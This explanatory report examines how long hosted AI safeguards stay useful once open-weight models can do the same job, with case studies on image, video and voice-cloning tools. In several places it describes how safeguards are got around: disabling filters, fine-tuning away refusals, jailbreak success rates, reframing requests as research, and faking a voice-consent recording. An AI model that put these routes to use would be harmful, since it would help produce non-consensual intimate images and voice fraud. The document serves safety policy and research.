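# How long API-level AI safeguards stay useful once open-weight equivalents appear

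## What is an API-level safeguard, and what does an open-weight model change?

An API-level safeguard is a protection on an AI model that depends on the provider controlling access to the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable models on their own servers. Customers reach these hosted models through an app or an API, a programming interface that lets other software send requests. The provider can refuse a request, screen inputs and outputs, check who is asking, and close an account. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. It works without a provider, so nobody can apply those controls. The difference became a practical problem in 2022, when open image generators appeared within months of OpenAI's heavily restricted DALL-E 2. It now also arises for voice cloning, hacking and biology.

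### One request on a hosted service

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a named woman and asks an image generator to show her naked. On a hosted service, the user first needs an account, and some models require further checks. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for business records or a physical government ID, possibly with a selfie, and a person can verify only one account or organisation. Someone who fails the check keeps their existing access, so the check restricts only particular models and features.

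The request then goes through several filters. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a language model compares the request with the company's policies and can refuse it before the image generator receives anything. A separate monitoring model examines the text and the uploaded photograph. If both pass, the request reaches the generator, which OpenAI has trained not to produce harmful output. Finally, the monitor inspects the finished picture before the user sees it.

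OpenAI tested this arrangement with prompts written to break its rules. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the system blocked 89.1% of the prompts in the sexual category, produced a harmless picture for 10.4% and showed the user a violating picture for 0.52%. The previous version showed a violating picture for 2.07%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the prompts were deliberately difficult, these figures do not describe ordinary traffic. Across all categories, 77% of the prompts produced a harmless picture, compared with only about a tenth in the sexual category. This suggests that the protection in the sexual category came mostly from the checks around the image generator.

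A refused request also leaves a record. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of all API use for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, responses and classifier results. Approved business customers can have their content left out, although OpenAI still scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for human review. Many requests come through another firm's app, and for these OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that the developer attach a stable identifier to each end user, which makes it possible to trace abuse to one person instead of cutting off the whole app.

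The last step is to ban the user. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) gives the fullest account of this step, for child abuse material. The company closes the account and reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, it filed 126,597 reports between January and June 2026. Some banned users come back with new accounts, and an investigations team looks for them.

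### The same request on a downloaded model

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) covers both situations, because the company sells access to hosted image models and also publishes weights. It filters requests on its hosted service, monitors for abuse and may ban violators. For one hosted model, it specified that developers using the API cannot adjust or remove the filters for child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. For its most capable downloadable models, the same filters are a licence condition. The download page for one of them, *FLUX.2-dev*, asks visitors to share contact information and accept the terms. After that, the model is on the user's machine, and the request for the woman's picture is handled as follows.

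| Layer on a hosted service | What remains after the download |
|---|---|
| Account check | A form on the official page; a copy from another source may come without one |
| Input filter | The developer supplies one, and the user decides whether to run it |
| Trained refusal | Still in the weights, until someone alters them |
| Output filter | Optional in practice, like the input filter |
| Logging | Nothing that the developer can read |
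| Ban | No account to close; the developer can send takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse the model |

The licence and any statute against such images still legally bind the user, but no one checks the request before the model makes the picture. Two of the smaller FLUX.2 models lack even the licence condition, because they carry Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that sets no rules about what people use the software for.

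This is a general feature of open release, not a lapse by one company. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that publishing filters alongside a model can be valuable, but users can trivially switch them off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights. They observe that customer checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment all require the developer to control the interface between user and model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

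### Why trained refusals do not fill the gap

One layer of safeguards stays in a model after it is downloaded, and developers can strengthen it. Black Forest Labs removes nude and pornographic pictures from its training data, then trains its models further to suppress certain concepts. The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack its FLUX.2 models and several competitors with nearly 4,000 prompts. The extra training had cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, and the released models showed less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight models. These large effects probably stop a good deal of casual misuse. However, Cinder tested the models as shipped, so its evaluation could not measure what happens once someone modifies them, or confirm the company's expectation that this will be harder than with rival models.

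Refusals built into a model's weights are vulnerable because anyone who has the weights can modify them to remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that resistance to tampering can at best make this onerous. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that developers sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident when they adapt it with harmless data.

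Not every user has to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of user: ordinary users who leave the weights alone, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. A professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Because one capable group has to do this only once, the difficulty of altering a model provides less protection than it seems to.

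Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, because later users cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk, but that it does little against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where harmful and useful skills overlap. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt.

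An open release is also irreversible, whereas a company that hosts a model can still release its weights later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published with open weights the same year. When they wrote, people were downloading it more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, and OpenAI had no way to recall those copies. A hosting site can make a model harder to find by removing it from its pages, but it cannot delete copies on private machines.

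Safeguards on hosted models can still fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. Providers therefore combine several imperfect layers of protection. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider of a hosted model normally has a record of each attempt and can fix the weakness for every user at once.

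### Two measurements of modified models

How much do the refusals hold back? Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to put a number on it. They took two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and tested them with safeguards intact and with safeguards removed. Each test had two parts. For compliance, the researchers posed 1,111 openly harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and counted how often the model answered. For knowledge, they used an existing set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless material, scored so that a model's reluctance to answer would not hide what it knew. They then multiplied the scores:

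effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The "safety gap" is the difference in this product of accuracy and compliance before and after removing the safeguards. On the biology questions, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. For a model with 85% accuracy, raising compliance from 5% to 95% would raise the product from roughly 0.04 to 0.81. The gap grows with scale because larger models know more and the intact models refuse at almost any size. Tests of the intact model reveal almost none of this gap, so Dombrowski and colleagues call them misleading as a guide to misuse of open weights.

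The score is a fairly rough proxy. It combines willingness to answer dangerous questions with knowledge shown on harmless ones, so it will be too high if models are worse at the dangerous material. Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't show that a model could guide someone through building a weapon. One of the two removal techniques lowered the quality of answers to ordinary questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the other had no material effect. The study covers only two model families, neither with safeguards designed to resist tampering.

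In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses covering 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse in the organisation's catalogue. Each prompt was a single text message with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. Two of the models were community-made versions of open models with the refusals removed, and anyone could download them from mainstream sites at the time. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

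Two models are a small sample, and each percentage is based on only about ninety responses if every model answered the same number of prompts. A high compliance rate also doesn't show that the answers were good, since a modified model can agree to everything and answer badly. Still, the result is consistent with the toolkit's, and it comes from copies that an unskilled person could have obtained.

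Across the pilot's 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% gave a warning and then supplied the content. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Anthropic's Claude, a hosted model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. An open-weight model can therefore refuse as well as a hosted one when it is released, but it cannot keep refusing after someone has altered it.

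### Whether an alternative exists, and whether people use it

These measurements concern whether a tool exists that will do what a hosted service refuses. An *open equivalent* is an open-weight model good enough to do the task that a hosted safeguard blocks. A model that can turn a photograph into a convincing nude is an open equivalent for that purpose, even if it is worse than the best hosted models at other tasks, such as writing code. The *lag* is the time between when a capability first appears in a hosted model and when it first appears in an open-weight one.

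Debates about safeguards often confuse whether an open equivalent exists with whether the people a safeguard blocks will use it. *Displacement* is the share of blocked misuse that people carry out with another tool instead. If a filter stops 1,000 attempts and the users complete 300 of them elsewhere, displacement is 30% and the filter has prevented 700. A safeguard that blocks *N* attempts therefore prevents *N*(1 − *d*) of them, where *d* is displacement. When an open equivalent appears, *d* can rise, but it does not automatically reach 1.

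How far it rises depends on *friction*, meaning the effort, skill, money or risk involved in using the alternative. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, whereas some image models run on consumer hardware. Other people can lower the friction. A *fine-tuned variant* is a copy of an open-weight model that someone has adapted by further training, often with a small add-on file called a LoRA. People who use the variant don't have to do that training themselves. A *nudify service* is a website, bot or app that makes sexual images from ordinary photographs of real people, and its customers only have to upload a picture, without running a model themselves.

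*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release or a policy change adds to what existing tools make possible. A lab that drops a filter adds little marginal risk if people can already get the same result easily elsewhere, although many small additions can accumulate into a large one. The *shelf life* of a safeguard is the time from its introduction until the harm it prevents no longer justifies the burden it imposes. Shelf life can outlast the lag, because people may not all move to the open equivalent as soon as it appears. If displacement is low, a safeguard that imposes little burden can stay worthwhile long afterwards, while a burdensome safeguard against a minor harm may not be worth having even before an open equivalent exists.

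A short lag can also be useful if defenders act during it. The *preparation window* is the time they have before a restricted capability becomes available without safeguards. One way to use it is *restricted access*, or offering the capability only to vetted users or partners. Developers who plan to publish their weights can do this too. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners examined the model GLM-5.3 first, wider access and an API followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete.

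It is much harder to find out whether people use an open equivalent than whether one exists. A lab can check whether one exists by downloading a model and testing it. A hosted provider that blocks a request may see the person try again, but not what they do elsewhere, and the developer of an open model sees nothing after the download. Evidence about completed abuse only partly helps. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so offenders clearly do use open equivalents. That doesn't show how many of them a hosted service had refused first, or how many other people gave up after being refused.

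## What happened to image and video safeguards after open models arrived?

Closely guarded hosted models and nearly unguarded open ones have been available together longest in image generation. The guarded model came out about four months before the open one in 2022, and people have been able to choose between the two kinds for more than four years.

### Ten safeguards and a leak

OpenAI first showed DALL-E 2 to outside users in April 2022. The model turned a written description into a realistic picture within seconds and could alter parts of an existing one. People had faked photographs before, but earlier methods took skill, time or many pictures of the target.

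*OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, an essay from later that year by Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, lists ten measures that OpenAI took against misuse. Before the release, the company removed offensive material from the training data, tested the model internally and had an independent team look for problems. It kept the weights and architecture private. Users had to register with an email address, explain why they wanted access, and wait for a place. One filter blocked prompts that contained explicit content or famous people's names, and another screened the finished images. OpenAI suspended people who entered too many suspicious prompts, and it kept updating the system as problems came up.

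These measures seem to have worked on the hosted model. Casper and his co-authors knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive pictures, and they had seen Reddit users complain that they had tried, failed and lost their accounts. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that researchers later got some sexual content past the filters. However, they found no evidence that anyone had used the model at scale to make intimate pictures of particular people.

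Stability AI gave its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to researchers first and planned a wider release on 22 August 2022, but the weights leaked a few days early. Users of the forum 4chan reportedly used the leaked model to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities (AI Incident Database, *Incident 314*, dated 17 August).

Stable Diffusion's public release came 131 days after the DALL-E 2 paper, which Casper and his co-authors date to 13 April. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and the software included a safety classifier whose settings could be "readily adjusted". Users could also switch the classifier off. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues found that the filter was poorly documented and easy to bypass, and that it covered only sexual content, not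 violence or gore.

In September OpenAI loosened two restrictions. On the 19th it began letting users upload and edit photographs of real people's faces, which it had blocked for fear of deepfakes. On the 28th it ended the waiting list, so anyone could sign up and start immediately.

### Better filters or more competition?

OpenAI said it removed DALL·E's waitlist and allowed users to upload and edit faces because its safety systems had improved. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), it wrote that experience with real users had helped it make the filters harder to get past and build new ways to detect misuse. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* reported OpenAI's claim that the new filters raised fewer false alarms. The company also cited demand from users, including a surgeon who wanted to show patients possible results. Users still needed consent from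 anyone in a photograph they uploaded, but PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* found it unclear how OpenAI would enforce that.

A 2022 news story, *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API*, set the decision "in the context of" start-ups with more accessible generators, naming Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Weights & Biases' *The Waitlist For DALL·E 2 Is Gone* gave two possible explanations, that the developers now thought the system was stable enough and that Stable Diffusion was becoming the internet's default image generator.

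The dates suggest that OpenAI could have been responding to a rival or following its own plan. It allowed faces 28 days after Stable Diffusion's public release and dropped the waiting list nine days after that, which suggests a response. But OpenAI had been letting more people in since the spring. It started with 200 users, began adding up to 1,000 a week in May, and passed a million after it introduced paid access in the summer. It might well have reached open sign-up by the autumn anyway.

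It is clearer which safeguards OpenAI kept than why it relaxed the others. It ended the waiting list after about five months and relaxed a blanket ban on one type of input. It kept its filters on sexual content and said it had strengthened them. This fits both explanations, because a waiting list inconveniences every customer, while a filter on sexual images affects far fewer. OpenAI still blocks sexual images in 2026, long after anyone could make them with a downloaded model.

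### The weakest access link

Casper and his co-authors thought that OpenAI's precautions had still failed. They noted that the DALL-E 2 paper described much of how the model worked. Even without such details, they reasoned, a working demonstration makes it easier to raise money for a copy, because investors know it can be done. Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a main inspiration for its own model. Stability AI's users never had to accept OpenAI's terms or apply to OpenAI for access. Casper and his co-authors argued that a capability's availability depends on the "weakest access link", the least protected place where people can get it. They concluded that a developer who foresees copies and publishes anyway shares responsibility for what people do with them. They also faulted OpenAI's long report on the model's risks for barely mentioning copies.

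Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits a team led by researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich, who were building on their own earlier work on latent diffusion, the technique behind the model. They had published that work in 2021, before DALL-E 2 appeared, so "copycat" is not quite the right word for Stable Diffusion, and a capable open image generator was probably on its way regardless. OpenAI did contribute more than inspiration, though, because the first version of Stable Diffusion relied on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, which OpenAI had developed and openly released.

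Other readers objected in comments under the essay. One wrote that if OpenAI declined to build such a model, someone else would, and that the essay never measured the harm. Another observed that people also use cameras for sex crimes, yet society does not regulate cameras for that reason. The authors conceded that generators of offensive content were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and held that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers more time. That is plausible, but they did not estimate how long the delay would have been, and OpenAI's responsibility depends heavily on its length. OpenAI bears a good deal of responsibility if it brought the open model forward by two years, and much less if it did so by two months.

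The claim about availability is stronger, provided it is limited to what a determined person can obtain. It is weak evidence of how many people will make the effort. The essay acknowledges that measures people can get around may still hinder abuse "by adding friction", which fits poorly with its conclusion that OpenAI's efforts had failed.

Three years later Casper was a lead author of *Video Deepfake Abuse*, which disputes the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that one company's safeguards are pointless once another company has released a model without them. Kamachee and colleagues reply that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, whom modest obstacles may stop. They also draw a parallel with digital piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though the material stayed online. The parallel is suggestive but loose,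 because changing search results affects most people looking for pirated films, while a filter on one image generator affects only that generator's users.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after using an automatic filter to remove sexual images from the training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the filter was meant to prevent child abuse imagery. A model that has learned what both children and naked adults look like can combine the two, so he said a developer had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual material).

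Many users were angry. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* describes accusations of censorship and a community project, Unstable Diffusion, that planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque answered that anyone who wanted sexual content could add it back with further training. The new version was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating particular artists. Mostaque said this was a side effect of replacing OpenAI's CLIP with an open alternative whose training data contained fewer of both.

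Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, using three terms for sexual content. They found at least 179,345 pictures for the first generation of Stable Diffusion and 128 for the second, a ratio of about 1,400 to 1. They take this as strong evidence that filtering the training data works.

The ratio overstates the effect of filtering, because people hardly used the second generation for anything. The same study also counted fine-tuned variants, including 37,075 sexual variants of the first generation and 186 of the second, or 199 times as many. The first generation also had roughly 80 times as many non-sexual variants, based on the study's proportions. Sexual variants made up about a third of the first generation's total and about a sixth of the second's, so filtering roughly halved the sexual share, and the rest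 of the gap reflects the second generation's general unpopularity. The effects of filtering and unpopularity are hard to separate completely, since some users said they had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not make sexual pictures.

Stability AI's filter made Stable Diffusion 2.0 much less useful for abuse, but there is no sign that it reduced the amount of abuse. Version 1 was still available, and in early 2025 people were downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Users who disliked the safer model could keep using the older one at no cost and with no new skills. The weakest-link argument is most convincing in this situation.

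### Thirty-five thousand models of real people

The first version of Stable Diffusion was not especially convenient for targeting private individuals, and early misuse was mostly directed at celebrities. Within months, other developers had published software that adapted the model to a particular person using a few photographs, along with interfaces for people who could not program. Others built nudify services on top. According to *Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026), many of these applications are thin wrappers around open research code. Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.

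In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied the supply of such tools in three parts. They first collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". Almost all of these were for making realistic pictures of one identifiable person. There were 34,439 at the end of 2024, and people had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the subjects were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

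For the second part, the researchers collected 15,349 model variants from Civitai and Hugging Face, all based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, an open model family from Black Forest Labs. They excluded variants with few downloads and read the names and descriptions of the rest. About 2,080 were for making pictures of identifiable people, and 96% of these depicted women. None of the descriptions mentioned consent.

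Some creators reported training a new variant on as few as 20 pictures of the person, and a tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. This explains why the supply of variants grew so fast after Flux came out in August 2024. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai were for depicting real people.

These figures count tools, not images. A download may lead to thousands of pictures or to none, and many of the pictures are presumably not sexual. Only 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", although uploaders had reason to avoid those tags because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. But the study covers only public websites, so it misses whatever people share in private groups. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), a separate survey, supports the overall size. It found that 33,804 of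 the 221,304 Civitai items it examined were flagged as depicting a real person.

Supply was also concentrated. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 models, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. A website could therefore remove a large part of the catalogue by banning a few dozen prolific uploaders.

### What happened when Civitai banned them

In May 2025 Civitai went further and banned all models of real people, after new regulation and pressure from its payment processors. The aftermath is a rare visible case of displacement, though only of tools. Users organised to archive the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues had found only about 200 such models there, though by stricter criteria. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links for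 its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some of the models but not others.

Qiwei and colleagues see a game of whack-a-mole in which the models "simply migrated", but the numbers allow a more hopeful reading. If Civitai had about 35,000 such models and 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, about one in seven moved to the next most obvious place. The others became harder to find, at least for newcomers. But the 5,000 may well include the most popular models, at least one other website archives what Civitai deletes, and nobody can count the copies on private computers. The share of models that moved elsewhere was therefore probably well below 100%, but those models could have accounted for a much larger share of use.

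Hugging Face also lets people run models in a web browser, through small hosted apps called Spaces, which removes most of the remaining difficulty. In June 2026 the non-profit AI Forensics asked each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph. Seven did so without any adversarial prompting. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) also reports that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output.

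The organisation then set up its own image-editing Space, which recorded requests without producing pictures. It received 1,081 requests in a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. That is about 650 requests to a tool that did not advertise itself as suitable for adult content. Some may have been repeat attempts by people who got nothing back. The sample is also weak evidence about image users in general, since people with ordinary editing jobs have many other tools to choose from. Still, these Spaces show that open-weight models also reach the public through hosted services, whose operators could filter output much as OpenAI does, though few do.

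### The same sequence in video

Video followed images by about three years. By 2025, hosted systems such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo could make convincing clips, and several developers had released open models. Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's deleted models for ten popular open video families, and compared the families' shares of sexual and non-sexual results. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the largest shares on Civitai and in the archive. On Reddit it came second to Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, which had 24% of the non-sexual results and 46% of the sexual ones.

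| Where they searched | Wan's share of non-sexual results | Wan's share of sexual results |
|---|---|---|
| Models mentioned on Reddit | 16% | 40% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41% | 62% |
| Videos on Civitai | 91% | 94% |

Wan's share of the sexual results on Reddit was about two and a half times its share of the non-sexual ones, though it was not the most common model there. The last row shows hardly any difference because nearly everyone making videos with open models on Civitai used Wan, for both sexual and non-sexual content. The study uses sexual content as a proxy for non-consensual content because search results do not show who consented.

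Alibaba had reported filtering sexual material out of its training data, as Stability AI did for version 2.0, but this time users did not abandon the model. Alibaba published too little detail to show why. The filter may have been weak, or people may have added the ability to generate sexual material afterwards. Only one of the ten developers described in any detail safeguards added after the initial training, and none reported testing what its model could do after further training.

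The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts search for child abuse material online, provides the clearest counts of such material. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 13 AI-generated videos for 2024 and 3,443 for 2025. The charity says that the release of several open video models in 2025 "may also have contributed" to the increase, and its analysts saw offenders adopt these models immediately. The analysts also had the impression that people were moving from still images to video, although the charity does not record this.

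The Internet Watch Foundation explains that its total depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports to them, so the rise of more than 260 times doesn't measure how much more offenders produced. The rise also looks large partly because the starting figure was only 13. Reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse imagery of any kind rose much less, from 193 to 491. Still, a change in how analysts search is unlikely to account for thousands of videos, and the analysts found the newer ones far more realistic and elaborate. The timing suggests that open models contributed, but without a record of which tool made each video, nobody can say what share of the increase they caused.

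### New rules on real people, 2025 and 2026

Hosted providers have since taken different approaches. OpenAI kept its filter on sexual images, while xAI deliberately let its hosted Grok Imagine produce sexual video, which Kamachee and colleagues call fairly unusual among leading closed video generators. At the end of 2025, users targeted real people with Grok's image editor on a large scale. A hosted model can thus become the easiest route to misuse if its provider chooses not to use the controls it has.

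Governments have since begun to take that choice away. An April 2025 Arkansas law lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. The British government has moved to ban nudification tools, though it does not require companies to test their models before release. The broadest measure is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

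The regulation's ban on tools for making non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes two ways a system can fall under the ban. The first is if the system's purpose is to make such material, as with a nudify service. The second covers general-purpose tools if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or hears about.

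A hosted provider in Europe can no longer drop its filter on intimate images of real people just because an open model will make them anyway, since the legal duty applies even if users can get the images elsewhere. For open models, much will depend on what counts as a "significant" modification. Stable Diffusion's users in 2022 only had to switch off a filter, and a developer who released a similar model today would have trouble calling that significant. Regulators and courts have not yet decided whether downloading someone else's add-on file would count.

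## What happened to the restrictions on voice cloning?

OpenAI withheld its voice-cloning model in 2024, and in late 2026 most of its customers still cannot use its tools to copy a voice from a recording. Meanwhile, anyone can download a model that copies a voice from three seconds of speech.

### Samples and consent

A voice-cloning model takes a short recording of someone speaking and reads a new text aloud in that person's voice. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company's model, Voice Engine, does this. The model learned to predict the sounds a speaker is likely to make for a given text from recordings paired with transcripts. It needs no further training to clone a new voice. Given a 15-second sample and its transcript, it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result is close to how that speaker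 would have said the new text.

The celebrity models on Civitai did need that step, which left files that a website could find and delete. Voice cloning from a short sample needs no such file, so a hosted provider has its best chance to intervene when a user uploads the recording.

Providers mostly ask for consent when a customer uploads a voice to clone. OpenAI requires two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a fixed statement that they own the voice and agree to let OpenAI make a synthetic model of it. The upload fails if they depart from the script. The other is the sample to be cloned, which can be at most 60 seconds long, and OpenAI rejects it if the speaker doesn't match the one in the consent recording. Microsoft has a similar rule for its hosted service, but its statement includes the speaker's full name and the name of the company that will use the voice, which ties the consent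 to one customer.

The check has an obvious weakness because its sentence is public. Someone with another cloning tool could generate it in the victim's voice, and OpenAI mentions no test for synthetic speech in its instructions. But a person who can do that already has a clone of the victim, so they gain at most a better one. The check still stops people who have only a recording of the victim, and it takes an honest customer about a minute.

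Hosted services can also block particular voices, vet their customers, and add a watermark, a signal hidden in the audio that lets the provider recognise its own output later. A block list protects politicians and film stars, but not a private person whose voice a fraudster plans to imitate in a phone call to relatives.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. It used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies from September 2023 and for six preset voices in its API from November. All of these voices were based on recordings by professional actors. For months, therefore, the public could use Voice Engine only with voices OpenAI had chosen.

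OpenAI described the cloning feature publicly on 29 March 2024, in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*. A small group of partners had been testing it privately since late 2023. One of them, HeyGen, translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice. Doctors at Lifespan, a US health system, used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

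Partners using OpenAI's Voice Engine had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. It said that any broad release should also include a check that the speaker was knowingly taking part and a "no-go voice list" to stop people copying prominent figures. It decided not to release the model widely for the time being, and that had not changed when it wrote about Voice Engine again that June. It also announced then that GPT-4o, its new model with built-in speech, would speak only in preset voices.

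By late 2026 OpenAI sells a custom-voice product, but only eligible customers who go through its sales team can clone a voice from a recording. An approved organisation can make up to 20 such voices. The consent check is much like the one OpenAI proposed in 2024, although the instructions don't mention a no-go list. They don't mention Voice Engine either, so the product may use a newer model. Agreements that OpenAI will retain none of a customer's data don't cover voice creation, so the company presumably has a record of who made each voice.

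OpenAI has opened a related feature to all API customers, which creates a voice from a description in words of qualities such as accent, pitch and pace. The feature seems recent, since OpenAI lists a version of the underlying model dated 1 October 2026. OpenAI forbids children's voices and requests to imitate a named person. A short description can hardly capture what makes a private individual's voice recognisable, so developers get a distinctive voice with much less risk of impersonation.

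OpenAI has been stricter about voices than about images. It dropped its ban on editing real people's faces within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, but it has restricted the copying of real voices for more than two and a half years since the preview.

### What the withholding achieved

When OpenAI announced its decision, several start-ups already offered voice cloning, some of them to the general public, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024), an Associated Press story. Open cloning tools existed too, but people OpenAI turned away didn't need them, because they could upload the same recording to another hosted service. In the spring of 2024, commercial rivals probably weakened the effect of OpenAI's decision more than open weights did.

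The restriction may have mattered more for people who weren't looking for a cloning tool. ChatGPT had a very large audience, and a button for copying any voice would have introduced cloning to users who would never have searched for a specialist service. Any estimate of how many would have misused it is a guess.

OpenAI also urged institutions to phase out voice authentication, in which a bank or other service recognises customers by how they sound, because a good clone could fool it. It called for public education, policies to protect people's voices and better ways to trace where audio comes from. By its own account, it had been showing the technology to policymakers "at the highest levels" since the summer of 2023, more than six months before the public preview. That gave policymakers some time to prepare, though not much given what the start-ups were selling.

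It is much less clear whether anyone used it. OpenAI described its briefings but named no bank that had changed its login as a result. Voice authentication still seems to be in use. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (November 2026) still listed attempts to fool speaker-verification systems among the risks of a new cloning model.

OpenAI also probably didn't need to withhold the model to deliver its warning. It could have demonstrated the model to policymakers, published the same advice to banks and sold the product with a consent check. The refusal to release it did attract attention, since it was the headline of the Associated Press story, and a company that forgoes sales may be more believable when it says its product is dangerous. That benefit is real but hard to measure.

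The rivals also limited the policy's harm to legitimate users. A film translator or a patient who could not get Voice Engine could buy voice cloning elsewhere. Withholding it probably had modest effects on both misuse and legitimate use.

### VibeVoice

Microsoft took the opposite approach in 2025 and then tried to reverse it. The project log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) and traces left by users show what happened almost day by day.

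- **25 August:** Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, an open model that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers.
- **26 August:** The weights of a larger version, with about seven billion parameters, followed.
- **28 August:** A ready-made online notebook let people run the smaller version without a powerful computer of their own.
- **4 September:** A user uploaded a copy of the larger model to Hugging Face. Microsoft may already have taken down the original by then.
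- **5 September:** Microsoft announced that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code.
- **6 September:** The maintainers of a community copy announced that unofficial training code was on its way.

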